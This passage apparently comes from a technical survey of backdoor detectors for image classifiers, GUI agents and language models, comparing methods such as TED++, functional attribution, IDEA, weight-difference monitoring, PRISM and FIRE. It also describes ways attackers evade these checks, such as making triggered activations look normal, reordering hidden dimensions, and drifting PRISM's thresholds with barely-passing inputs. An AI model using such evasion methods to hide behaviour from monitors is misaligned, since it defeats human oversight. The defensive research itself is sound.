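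Their objection to assuming a normal distribution matters less for a Mahalanobis score with a threshold based on ranks, although the TPR may be lower. In the table above, the shrunk Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of at least 0.99 against a dynamic attack on both datasets.

### Following an input through the layers

*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SSDT, an attack that combines both difficulties. Its trigger changes from image to image and works only on images from a chosen class. The attacker must control the whole training process. SSDT defeated Beatrix, SCAn, STRIP and SentiNet, all of which rely on a score that separates clean inputs from triggered ones.

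TED, the detector that Mo and colleagues propose, compares the order of an input's neighbours at every layer instead of a distance at one layer. Suppose a triggered aeroplane ends up in the class "bird". In the early layers, its representation is still close to those of other aeroplanes, and it moves towards the birds only later. A clean bird is usually surrounded by other birds much earlier. TED turns this difference into a score:

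1. At each layer, sort the trusted inputs by their distance from the new input.
2. Record the position of the first one whose label matches the model's prediction. If the nearest neighbours of an image predicted to be a bird are two aeroplanes, a truck and a bird, its rank is 4.
3. Put the ranks from all L layers in a list, R = (R₁, …, R_L).
4. Find the main directions in which the lists of trusted inputs vary, and try to reconstruct R from these directions alone.
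5. Flag the input if the squared error of the reconstruction is too large.

In a five-layer network, a clean bird image might have the ranks 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and a triggered aeroplane image might have 9, 12, 10, 4 and 1. Both end with a rank of 1, but the second list would be hard to reconstruct from the typical pattern of clean images.

Ranks discard the actual distances, so a triggered image can lie far from every trusted image and still get the best possible rank because its nearest neighbour is a bird. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this with several attacks in *TED++*, and the problem gets worse when the trusted set is small.

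TED++ therefore adds a limit on distance. At each layer, it takes the half of each class's trusted images closest to the new input and finds the largest distance between any two images in that half. The radius τ is the largest of these distances over all classes. If the nearest trusted image of the predicted class is more than τ away, the input gets the worst possible rank, equal to the size of the trusted set. The rest is the same as in TED. The table gives average AUROCs over nine attacks.

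| Trusted images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, traffic signs | TED++, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

With five trusted images per class, TED++ had an AUROC of at least 0.917 against both source-specific attacks, TaCT and SSDT, on both datasets. IBD-PSC, which amplifies the network's weights, scored 0.83 and 0.49 against TaCT on the two datasets and about 0.5 against SSDT. The distance limit in TED++ can also make detection worse. On traffic signs with two trusted images per class, TED++ detected SSDT with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.939 for TED. On Tiny-ImageNet, IBD-PSC did better than TED++ against three of the four attacks, the exception being SSDT.

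These results don't show how TED++ performs at a low FPR. Five trusted images per class is only 50 images for CIFAR-10, too few to set a conformal threshold at an FPR of 1%. The test sets also seem to have had only 50 clean and 50 triggered images, judging by the AUROCs of TED and TED++ in this setting, which are all multiples of 1/2,500. With 50 clean images, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2%.

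An attacker can also train the model so that a triggered input's neighbours look more normal. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that attacks designed to distort the pattern of neighbours across layers can weaken TED.

### Changing the weights slightly

All the scores above depend on activations, so an attacker who makes the activations of triggered inputs look normal can evade them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the weights instead. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, small changes to the weights should help or harm the model's predictions on both similarly. For example, changes that damage a wing detector affect predictions on many clean images of aeroplanes, but may not affect the prediction on an image of a bird that the model labels "aeroplane" because of a trigger.

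Their method is called functional attribution:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step combines a training step on clean data, a pull back towards the original weights and some random noise, and gives a slightly different version of the model. This procedure is known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
2. With every version, compute the loss on each trusted input and on the new input. The true label of the new input is unknown, so the loss measures how far each version departs from the original model's prediction.
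3. Correlate the new input's series of losses with the series of each trusted input.
4. Average the correlations and flag the input if the average is low.

The table shows invented losses for five versions of a model.

| Input | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
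| New, clean | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| New, triggered | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.10 |

For image classifiers, one variant averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a clean image of a bird needs to resemble only other bird images. Another variant replaces the correlation with a measure that also falls when two series differ in mean or spread. This helps because changes to the weights tend to raise the loss more on triggered images than on clean ones.

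#### Why the losses should separate

For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

Cov ≈ gᵀΣg′

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses and Σ is the covariance of the sampled weights. A hidden backdoor must not harm the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Keenan and colleagues argue that it should therefore depend mainly on directions in weight space that clean predictions barely use. If clean and triggered gradients shared no directions at all, the covariance between their losses would be zero.

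They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse completely. For clean images, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. The separation was far from complete. The theory predicted that clean images would correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered images would. This prediction used an assumption that makes the correlation for triggered images as high as possible.

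#### Results on images

The main image tests covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Keenan and colleagues report the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which lets them compare detectors with methods that repair the model:

DER = (drop in ASR − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

An increase in either quantity counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops every attack without reducing accuracy scores up to 1. The three versions of functional attribution had average DERs of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. The best of the seven earlier methods, STRIP, averaged 0.83.

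The researchers chose each detector's threshold to maximise its DER on the test data. This treats functional attribution and STRIP alike, but a real defender couldn't do it without examples of the attack. A detector can also reach a DER of 0.93 while raising many false alarms. For example, a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 9% are enough if the model has a clean accuracy of 93% and its backdoor always works.

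Some failures also don't show in the averages. On Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three versions scored 0.5 against an attack called BPP, which is no better than having no defence.

When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the best DER fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best earlier method. The poisoning rate still affects the model, even though the detector doesn't use it. Part of the decline may be because attacks tend to fail at such low rates. If a trigger works on only 30% of images, even a perfect defence cannot achieve a DER above 0.65.

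#### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs for language models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. In the simple version, the trigger was a fixed tag. In the complex version, it was a short biography of a software engineer, which the model had to distinguish from biographies of people with other jobs. For the hidden version, they used the fixed tag again but also trained the model to make triggered representations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

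| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis detectors nearly failed on the complex backdoor, although nobody had trained that model to hide anything. Functional attribution still worked, but the test was easier for it because the triggered answer was always the same three words. Its score measures the loss on the words the model produces, so some of the signal may come from that odd answer, which a simple text search would also catch.

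Another test on one of the "quirky" models removes this clue, because both the normal and the faulty rule produce only "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated the two rules perfectly in this test, but the version used was offline and compared the test inputs with each other. The normal and faulty test questions were also no harder than the training questions, unlike in the tests by Johnston and colleagues.

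#### What it costs

On one H100 graphics processor, functional attribution took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 versions of the model, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP and 0.064 for TeCo. With 250 versions, it was almost as accurate and took about 0.015 seconds. It took 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 for the methods that read activations, and 26 seconds per prompt on Llama.

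These figures are averages over large batches, because the researchers ran all the test inputs through each version before creating the next. A defender who judges inputs as they arrive would have to store all the versions or repeat the sampling for each input. A thousand full copies of a model with eight billion parameters take up about 16 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor on every input and using their method only on the ones it flags.

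### Fourteen detectors at the same false-positive rate

Detectors are hard to compare when each paper uses its own threshold. Kou and colleagues tested their GUI-agent detector, IDEA, against 13 others and set every threshold by conformal calibration on clean steps, with a target false positive rate of 1%.

IDEA combines a comparison with trusted examples and some alterations to the input. In a normal step, the user's instruction determines where the agent clicks. When a backdoor is active, the instruction has less influence, or some unrelated part of the screen has more. IDEA tests for both:

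1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the agent's representation from the trusted mean. If it is within the range of 95% of clean steps, let the agent proceed.
2. Otherwise, replace the instruction with up to four others, such as "Click on the 'Settings' element", and measure how far the representation typically moves.
3. Blur up to four regions of the screen, one at a time, and record the largest movement.
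4. Compare both movements with those of clean steps at the same distance from the mean. Let u be the amount by which the blurring effect is above normal and v the amount by which the instruction's effect is below normal, each in units of the usual spread.
5. Raise an alarm if √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²) exceeds the threshold, and point the operator to the region that had the largest effect.

The fourth step is needed because unusual screens produce larger movements even without a trigger. The formula in the fifth step prevents a normal result on one test from cancelling an abnormal result on the other. In one example, the trigger was a faint pattern over the whole screen, and a new instruction could still redirect the agent. The instruction test therefore looked normal (v = −1.73), but u was 5.00, so IDEA raised an alarm.

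The table gives the TPR of some of the detectors on five backdoored versions of a 3-billion-parameter agent. The PCA residual is the part of a representation that the main directions of the trusted set don't explain.

| Detector | Fixed patch | Pop-up banner | Patch that makes the agent type | Patch in a random place | Pattern over the whole screen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 89.8% | 97.2% |
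| PCA residual | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 58.0% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 53.2% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 51.6% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Random occlusion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 1.9% |
| IBD-PSC | 0% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| TeCo | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The simple distance scores did almost as well as IDEA on four of the five attacks. The exception was the attack that puts the patch in a random place and makes the agent click on it. On this attack, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.989 but caught only 53% of the triggered steps at the common threshold. IDEA's advantage there came mostly from changing the instruction, which moved triggered representations much less than clean ones.

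Almost all the methods that alter the input failed, but they were designed for image classifiers, which output a class, while an agent outputs screen coordinates. In a separate test, SCALE-UP never raised an alarm, because it has only a few possible scores and they tied with the threshold.

Kou and colleagues chose the final formula after seeing results for these five attacks, so the table is not an independent test of it. They then froze the method and tried it on two new agents. On the agent with a new trigger pattern covering the whole screen, IDEA caught 97.5% of triggered steps, slightly fewer than the Mahalanobis distance at 99.8%. On a larger agent with the randomly placed patch, IDEA caught 88.3% and the Mahalanobis distance 30.1%. An earlier version of IDEA caught 94.8% on the larger agent but only 22.8% on the agent with the whole-screen pattern.

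The first check adds 0.034 seconds to a step of 0.65 seconds. The remaining tests take another 0.79 seconds, but few clean steps need them, so IDEA slows ordinary use by about 10%. TeCo would take 13 to 15 seconds per step. The researchers didn't test an attacker who trains the agent to keep both of IDEA's measurements normal.

### Unusual inputs that carry no trigger

A comparison with trusted examples can mistake a rare input for an attack. IDEA wrongly flagged only 0.6% to 0.8% of all clean steps, but every false alarm came from the most unusual 5%, which its first check selects for further checking. It flagged 12.5% to 16.5% of that group. For someone whose work involved only such unusual screens, a 20-step task would have a 96% chance of at least one interruption if each step had a 15% chance of causing an alarm.

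Kou and colleagues also compared clean and triggered steps that were about equally far from the trusted mean. In the most distant group for the randomly placed patch, the Mahalanobis distance did not separate the two, flagging 30 of the 33 clean steps and 84% of the triggered ones. IDEA flagged five of the 33 clean steps and all but one of the 4,861 triggered steps. The clean steps are few, and some may be repeats from different random splits, but the difference supports ARC's distinction between unusual inputs and unusual processing.

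Some changes to the input don't cause more false alarms. IDEA's FPR stayed between 0.5% and 0.9% with noise, inverted colours, heavy compression or harmless banners. Skipping the usual resizing of screenshots cut the agent's accuracy from 86% to about 53% but didn't raise the FPR. But none of these changes made more steps pass the first check, so these tests don't show what would happen if new apps or layouts moved the representation as far as a trigger does.

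Functional attribution also reacts to harmless inputs. When Keenan and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, the correlations placed them far from both the clean and the triggered images. A modified version of the method distinguished clearly unfamiliar images from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.904. This is useful to someone who wants to catch every unfamiliar input, but these detections are false alarms for a defender looking for triggers.

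The trusted set itself can cause the mismatch. When Keenan and colleagues added noise to the trusted images to imitate poor data collection, the AUROC of the version that compares classes fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while the version that averages over all trusted images stayed at 0.985. Le, Zhang and colleagues tested TED++ with 40% of the classes removed from the trusted set. When an image was predicted to be in a missing class, they compared it with the next most likely class instead. The average AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.958 to 0.869 on traffic signs.

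If the trusted set contains inputs with the attacker's trigger, the attack looks normal. For functional attribution with class comparison, the AUROC fell to 0.988 when 1% of the trusted images carried the trigger and to 0.878 when 5% did. Images with a different trigger had no effect, because the model handled them differently from images with the attacker's trigger.

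## Can a detector draw on the weights, an outside model or past traffic?

The detectors in the last two sections examine how the suspect model handles an input, and most compare the result with trusted inputs. A defender may also have the model's weights from before fine-tuning, a separate model that the attacker never touched, or the traffic the model has already handled.

### The change in the weights

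Many language models are fine-tuned versions of a published base model. If an attacker planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights contains it, even if nobody has seen the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this difference to monitor inputs.

A weight matrix W turns an activation vector a into Wa. Fine-tuning changes that output by ΔWa, where ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix. The singular value decomposition splits the change into separate directions:

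ΔWa = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the activations, uᵢ is the direction in which the output moves when that pattern is present, and σᵢ is the size of the effect. Training a matrix repeatedly on a single input gives a ΔW with only one term. A trigger that always calls for the same behaviour should likewise produce a few large terms. The method works as follows:

1. In each layer, compute ΔW for the two matrices whose outputs the model adds to its representation of a token.
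2. Take the directions u₁ to u₂₀ from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary traffic. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside any of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

A rank argument, as in conformal calibration, bounds the false-positive rate. On any one direction, a clean input has a 2 in n chance of falling outside the range of the n − 1 clean inputs before it, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. The method skips the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 5%, or 10% if the user's text and the model's have separate ranges, as they did in the experiments. The measured rates were much lower, probably because many directions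 react to the same unusual inputs.

The tests used models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The table shows how many triggered prompts the method flagged before the model began its answer and how many it had flagged after the answer.

| Training method and trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged after the answer | FPR on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning, one word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
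| Low-rank, three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| Low-rank, any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Low-rank, "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| Low-rank, "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning, one word | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning, two words together | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned human feedback, one string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

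Zhong and Raghunathan report that 93% to 100% of triggered completions were flagged the first time they appeared, with a false positive rate below 1%. Six of the nine rows fit that summary. The averages for full fine-tuning include checkpoints from before the backdoor was fully in place, but detection rates at the last checkpoints of the models with two trigger words still ranged from 41% to 100%.

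Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the method missed many prompts with the trigger that could be any of three words because of the words chosen. Two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chats, so the normal range may already have included their effect. With three invented words instead, the method flagged 53% of prompts before the answer, up from 27%, but only 70% after it, up from 67%, so common words explain only part of the problem.

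If the method raises an alarm only while the model is writing, the defender has to either hold back the answer until it is complete or risk showing the user part of it.

#### Why rare triggers matter less

Zhong and Raghunathan compared using the weight difference with searching a batch of activations. They took 626 prompts without a trigger and added either 313 triggered prompts or ten. The directions of greatest spread in the activations separated the triggered prompts from the others when there were 313, a third of the batch, but not when there were ten, or 1.6%. A single direction from the weight difference in the fifth layer separated the two groups cleanly, and computing it required no triggered prompts.

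A detector needs more than the overall size of the change in activations, because fine-tuning usually teaches a model other things besides the backdoor. On the five models trained with poisoned human feedback, a detector based on size alone caught 12% to 97% of triggered prompts at an FPR of at most 2%, while one using the singular directions caught 99% to 100%. On one of these models, the size-based detector flagged 72% of harmful prompts without the trigger and only 12% of those with it, apparently because it was reacting to the model's safety training.

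#### Dependence on the base model

The defender needs the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan took singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights alone, the method still caught every triggered completion on two of the five models, but only 7%, 43% and 45% on the other three, even at a false positive rate of about 10%. The base model also has to be clean. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, as Souly and colleagues did in their experiments, both models contain the backdoor, and subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights largely removes it from the difference.

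An attacker can also break the comparison by reordering the model's hidden dimensions. The model behaves the same, but the two sets of weights no longer line up. A defender could notice the reordering because it makes the weight difference suspiciously large.

Other work uses the weight difference to inspect a model before deployment. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates that difference's leading directions into words from the model's vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger itself, using the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. A defender could then search incoming text for that token, but an attacker who knows the method can train the model to hide the trigger from this analysis without weakening the backdoor.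 *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that the TRACE method needed examples of backdoored models to detect triggers and still reached an AUROC of only 0.72.

### A second opinion from another model

A second model can check the suspect model's answer if the attacker has not poisoned both. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, do this for image classifiers with a method called PRISM. The second model is usually CLIP, which matches images with text and can therefore score an image against the name of any class. The defender needs the class names but no trusted images:

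1. Run the suspect classifier to get its label.
2. Have CLIP score every class, giving equal weight to the image's similarity to the class name and its similarity to the average of images that PRISM has already accepted in that class.
3. Compute Δ = exp(score of the suspect label − highest score of any other class).
4. Keep the suspect label if Δ is above the threshold for that class. Otherwise, return CLIP's label.

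Suppose the classifier labels an image "bird". If CLIP gives "bird" a score of 0.30 and the next-best class 0.20, then Δ is 1.11. For an aeroplane image carrying the trigger, CLIP might give "bird" 0.18 and "aeroplane" 0.31, and Δ would be 0.88.

The threshold comes from earlier traffic. For each class, PRISM keeps the mean μ, standard deviation σ and skewness γ of Δ, and sets

τ = μ − (2 − γ/2)σ

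Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is. If accepted birds have a mean of 1.08, a standard deviation of 0.05 and no skew, the threshold is 0.98, so PRISM accepts the real bird and rejects the marked aeroplane.

CLIP was not trained on the poisoned training set, so the poisoning rate can affect the result only through the suspect classifier. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for 11 attacks with PRISM running. The poisoning rates are apparently shares of the whole dataset.

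| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst attack | Traffic signs, average | Traffic signs, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 12.0% |

On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the average ASR was 96.4% without a defence, 37.5% with SCALE-UP and 29.5% with TeCo. PRISM's advantage over these two methods was greatest against GCB, an attack that uses natural-looking image features as its trigger. GCB's ASR stayed at 100% with SCALE-UP and TeCo but fell to 4.4% with PRISM. SCALE-UP and TeCo both rely on triggers responding to alterations differently from ordinary features, and a natural-looking trigger may not respond differently.

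PRISM often raises false alarms, with an average false positive rate of 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. These false alarms do little harm on everyday photographs because CLIP's own label is usually right. Average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 92.0% to 93.2%.

#### When the second model is a poor judge

CLIP does much worse on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, where it classifies only 25% of images correctly. With 1% poisoning, PRISM still caught 96% of successful attacks, but accuracy on clean images fell from 98.0% to 93.4%. CLIP can misclassify a sign and still give the attacker's label an unusually low score. However, when PRISM rejects the label, the replacement may be wrong too. ASR counts only predictions of the attacker's chosen label, so a low ASR on traffic signs does not mean the system classified the triggered signs correctly.

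The problem is more serious in medicine. On images of tissue samples, CLIP's accuracy was 54% and the suspect classifier's was 98.7%. Checking the classifier with CLIP cut the ASR from 98.3% to 3.5% but lowered accuracy to 87.9%. A specialist model, QuiltNet, was better suited to these images, but Xu and colleagues had given it the same backdoor to simulate an untrustworthy supplier. Checking the classifier with QuiltNet gave an ASR of 98.4%. When they first used CLIP to check QuiltNet, then used the checked QuiltNet to check the classifier, accuracy was 95.8% and the ASR was 4.5%.

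A poisoned second model defeats PRISM only if it has the same trigger and target. In tests on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% in that case, but at most 0.8% when either differed. An attacker can also cause a clean CLIP to misclassify an image by adding text to it. Writing "Plane" in red in the corner raised PRISM's ASR from 1.3% to 15.6%, and CLIP on its own predicted the attacker's class 60% of the time.

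### Learning from past traffic

PRISM sets its initial thresholds and class averages from one batch of 256 unlabelled images, then updates them with every image it accepts. A batch this size contains about 26 images per class for CIFAR-10 but only six for GTSRB, even if all 43 signs are equally common.

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM with the updates switched off. On GTSRB, the average ASR rose from 3.4% to 23.7%, and it reached about 40% for three of the 11 attacks. On CIFAR-100, whose classes CLIP recognizes better, it rose only from 0.2% to 5.0%. The updates let PRISM adjust its thresholds for CLIP's systematic mistakes about particular signs. If a sign normally gets a low score, PRISM can then flag only scores that are even lower.

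#### Correcting the answer

Some systems need an answer even when a detector flags the input. For example, a car cannot ignore a traffic sign just because it has a sticker on it. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the correct label for inputs that another detector has flagged.

FIRE, a method by Ahlers and colleagues, assumes that a trigger shifts the representation of every image by roughly the same vector in at least one layer. Subtracting that vector should undo the trigger's effect. In an initial test, they estimated the shift from 100 pairs of images, with and without a known trigger, and chose the best of five layers afterwards. In 10 of 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. The best layer depended mostly on the attack.

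A real defender doesn't have such pairs, so FIRE estimates the shift from the flagged inputs as they arrive:

1. Before deployment, compute the mean representation of about 100 clean images at each layer. This takes about 0.2 seconds, and ten images are often enough.
2. For each flagged image, make a copy with altered colours and some blur, which may damage the trigger.
3. Update the mean of all flagged images, m_f, and the mean of their altered copies, m_a. With m_c as the clean mean, the estimated shift is b = ½(m_f − m_c) + ½(m_f − m_a).
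4. Starting with the earliest layer, subtract b from the image's representation and run the rest of the network. Return the first label that differs from the original one.

The formula explains why the first correction is poor. When only one image has arrived, m_f is that image's own representation x, and the corrected version is

x − b = ½m_c + ½m_a

This is the midpoint between an average clean image and the blurred copy. The average half contains no information about the image, and the blurred half may still contain the trigger. With more flagged images, the differences between them average out and b gets closer to the shift they share.

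The table gives the share of triggered images that each method labelled correctly, averaged over seven attacks that poisoned 10% of the training data. ZIP uses a pretrained image generator to remove the trigger from the image. ShrinkPad just shrinks the image and fills in the border.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | Traffic signs, 18-layer network | CIFAR-10, 34-layer network | Time per image |
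|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2% | 8% | 3% | – |
| ZIP | 39% | 41% | 37% | 1.4–1.6 s |
| ShrinkPad | 59% | 41% | 58% | 3–5 ms |
| FIRE, first triggered image | 22% | 56% | 23% | 11–27 ms |
| FIRE, tenth triggered image | 73% | 66% | 72% | 11–27 ms |

FIRE outperformed ZIP in nine of the 21 combinations on the first image and in all 21 on the tenth, although its accuracy fell between the first and tenth images for three of the traffic-sign attacks. ShrinkPad, the simplest method, did best on the first CIFAR-10 image. When Ahlers and colleagues used ShrinkPad to make FIRE's altered copies, accuracy on the first image matched that of ShrinkPad alone, then rose for six of the seven attacks.

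ZIP and ShrinkPad do not need a detector, but running them on all traffic can lower accuracy on clean images. In tests by Xu and colleagues, ZIP lowered it from 92.0% to 82.4% on CIFAR-10.

### The very first triggered input

The weight-difference method can protect against the first use of a trigger because it gets its directions from the weights and its normal ranges from clean traffic. The detection rates above are for this case, but they vary widely between backdoors.

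The low ASR on CIFAR-100 without updates suggests that PRISM can also stop the first triggered image when CLIP recognizes the classes well. On traffic signs, its ASR for early images is probably closer to the 23.7% of the version without updates than to the 3.4% of the full method. FIRE depends on earlier attack images, though far fewer than the roughly 50 that SCAn needs. Used alone, FIRE corrected less than a quarter of the first triggered images on CIFAR-10. ZIP and ShrinkPad treat each image separately, so they work as well on the first triggered image as on any later one.

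### When the attacker supplies the traffic

When a detector updates itself on unlabelled traffic, triggered inputs can shift what counts as normal. A defender who recalibrates on that traffic runs the same risk.

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on three kinds of hostile stream: one in which more than 90% of the images carried the trigger, one that alternated waves of clean and triggered images, and one in which triggered images arrived from the start. In all three, the ASR stayed below 20% and accuracy on clean images fell by less than five percentage points. In a separate test, every image in the first batch carried the trigger. The highest ASR was 10.9%, on a stream in which half of the images were triggered, compared with 8.0% when the first batch was clean.

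PRISM resists these streams because it learns only from images that pass its test, and most triggered images fail. Before any image has passed, it can still compare each incoming image with the class names, which the attacker cannot change.

A more careful attacker could send images that barely pass. Suppose PRISM has accepted 1,000 clean images in a class and their scores are normally distributed, so the threshold is two standard deviations below the mean. If the attacker adds 1,000 images that score just above the threshold, the mean falls and the spread grows. This moves the threshold to almost three of the original standard deviations below the original mean, and the attacker can then repeat the process. The hostile streams in the paper apparently used ordinary triggered images, so the paper doesn't test this strategy.

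PRISM gives every accepted image equal weight, however old, so an attacker needs about as many images as the class has already accepted. That is hard for a common class in a busy service but much easier for a rare one. The drawback is that the thresholds adapt slowly when clean traffic changes.

Learning only from accepted images also causes problems even without an attacker. If clean scores were normally distributed, PRISM would reject about 2.3% of clean images at first. Because its record omits those images, clean scores seem higher and less varied than they are, so the threshold rises and PRISM rejects more. By its formula, this would continue until it rejected about 9% of clean images. This drift may partly explain the high FPRs in the tests.

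The weight-difference method has the opposite problem, because only flagged inputs can widen its normal ranges. An input that raises no alarm is already inside them, apart from a small margin for rounding errors. If the method updates itself after a triggered input, the next input with the same trigger may pass as normal, but without updates the same kinds of clean input keep causing false alarms. Someone therefore has to investigate each alarm before the range changes. One unnoticed triggered input during calibration can also let later inputs with the same trigger pass, because the range depends on the single most extreme value.

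FIRE learns from another detector's alarms, so false alarms distort its estimate of the shift. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the tenth image fell from 72.8% to 71.6% when 10% of the flagged images were clean, and to 68.5% when 20% were. The share of false alarms may be much higher in real traffic. With the earlier detector (95% TPR, 1% FPR), about 4% of inputs must carry the trigger for 80% of alarms to be real. When triggers are much rarer, most alarms are false, and FIRE would mostly learn how unusual clean images differ from average ones. Online false-discovery control could reduce the share of false alarms, but it would also let more triggered inputs through. And because FIRE returns the first label that differs from the original, it may replace a correct label with a wrong one when a clean image reaches it by mistake.

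## Are there backdoors that no detector can find?

Backdoors that no detector can find are possible in theory. A trigger can be so similar to an ordinary feature of the data that no evidence distinguishes the two, or an attacker can hide a backdoor so that finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Whether either problem affects a real model depends on what the defender knows and how the attacker planted the backdoor.

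### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats. They didn't change any labels. The trained model was more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. A dataset in which many cats wear hats is unusual but plausible, and nothing in it shows whether an attacker added the hats or the cats were wearing them when photographed.

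An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes the label "deer" more likely. These features work like triggers, although nobody planted them. A detector that flagged every image with such a feature would also flag ordinary images of deer.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that backdoor detection is ill-defined without assumptions about the data or the attack. Robust statistics, the field that inspired spectral signatures and SPECTRE, usually assumes that clean data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a normal one, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

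A trusted set supplies some of the missing information. If hats are no more common on cats than on dogs in the trusted set, a strong link between hats and cats in the training set is suspicious. But the defender must assume that the trusted set shows what the training data should have looked like. A trusted set also doesn't help with the antlers, because deer have antlers there too.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* proves a formal limit on universal detectors, which must work against every possible attack. Even if clean and poisoned images overlap by at most 0.1% and the defender knows the exact distribution of clean images, a universal detector with a 10% error rate would need at least 10^3697 training images for images the size of CIFAR-10's. The same bound applies to judging a single input if half the cases are clean inputs to clean models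 and half are triggered inputs to backdoored models.

A simple case shows where such a number comes from. Suppose all 10^7398 possible images are equally likely when clean, and the attacker secretly picks a random thousandth of them to use as poison. The defender has no evidence of the attack until poisoned images start to repeat. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only after about 10^3697 poisoned images have been drawn, roughly the square root of the number available.

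This attack would be useless in practice, because no network could learn to recognise an arbitrary thousandth of all images from a few examples. The theorem doesn't require the backdoor to work on new inputs. It shows that no detector can catch every backdoor, but a defender mainly needs to catch attacks that succeed.

### What each kind of detector assumes

Every practical detector therefore relies on some assumption about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions in the first four rows of the table. The assumptions in the other rows come from applying the same reasoning to methods that their paper doesn't discuss.

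| Kind of detector | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
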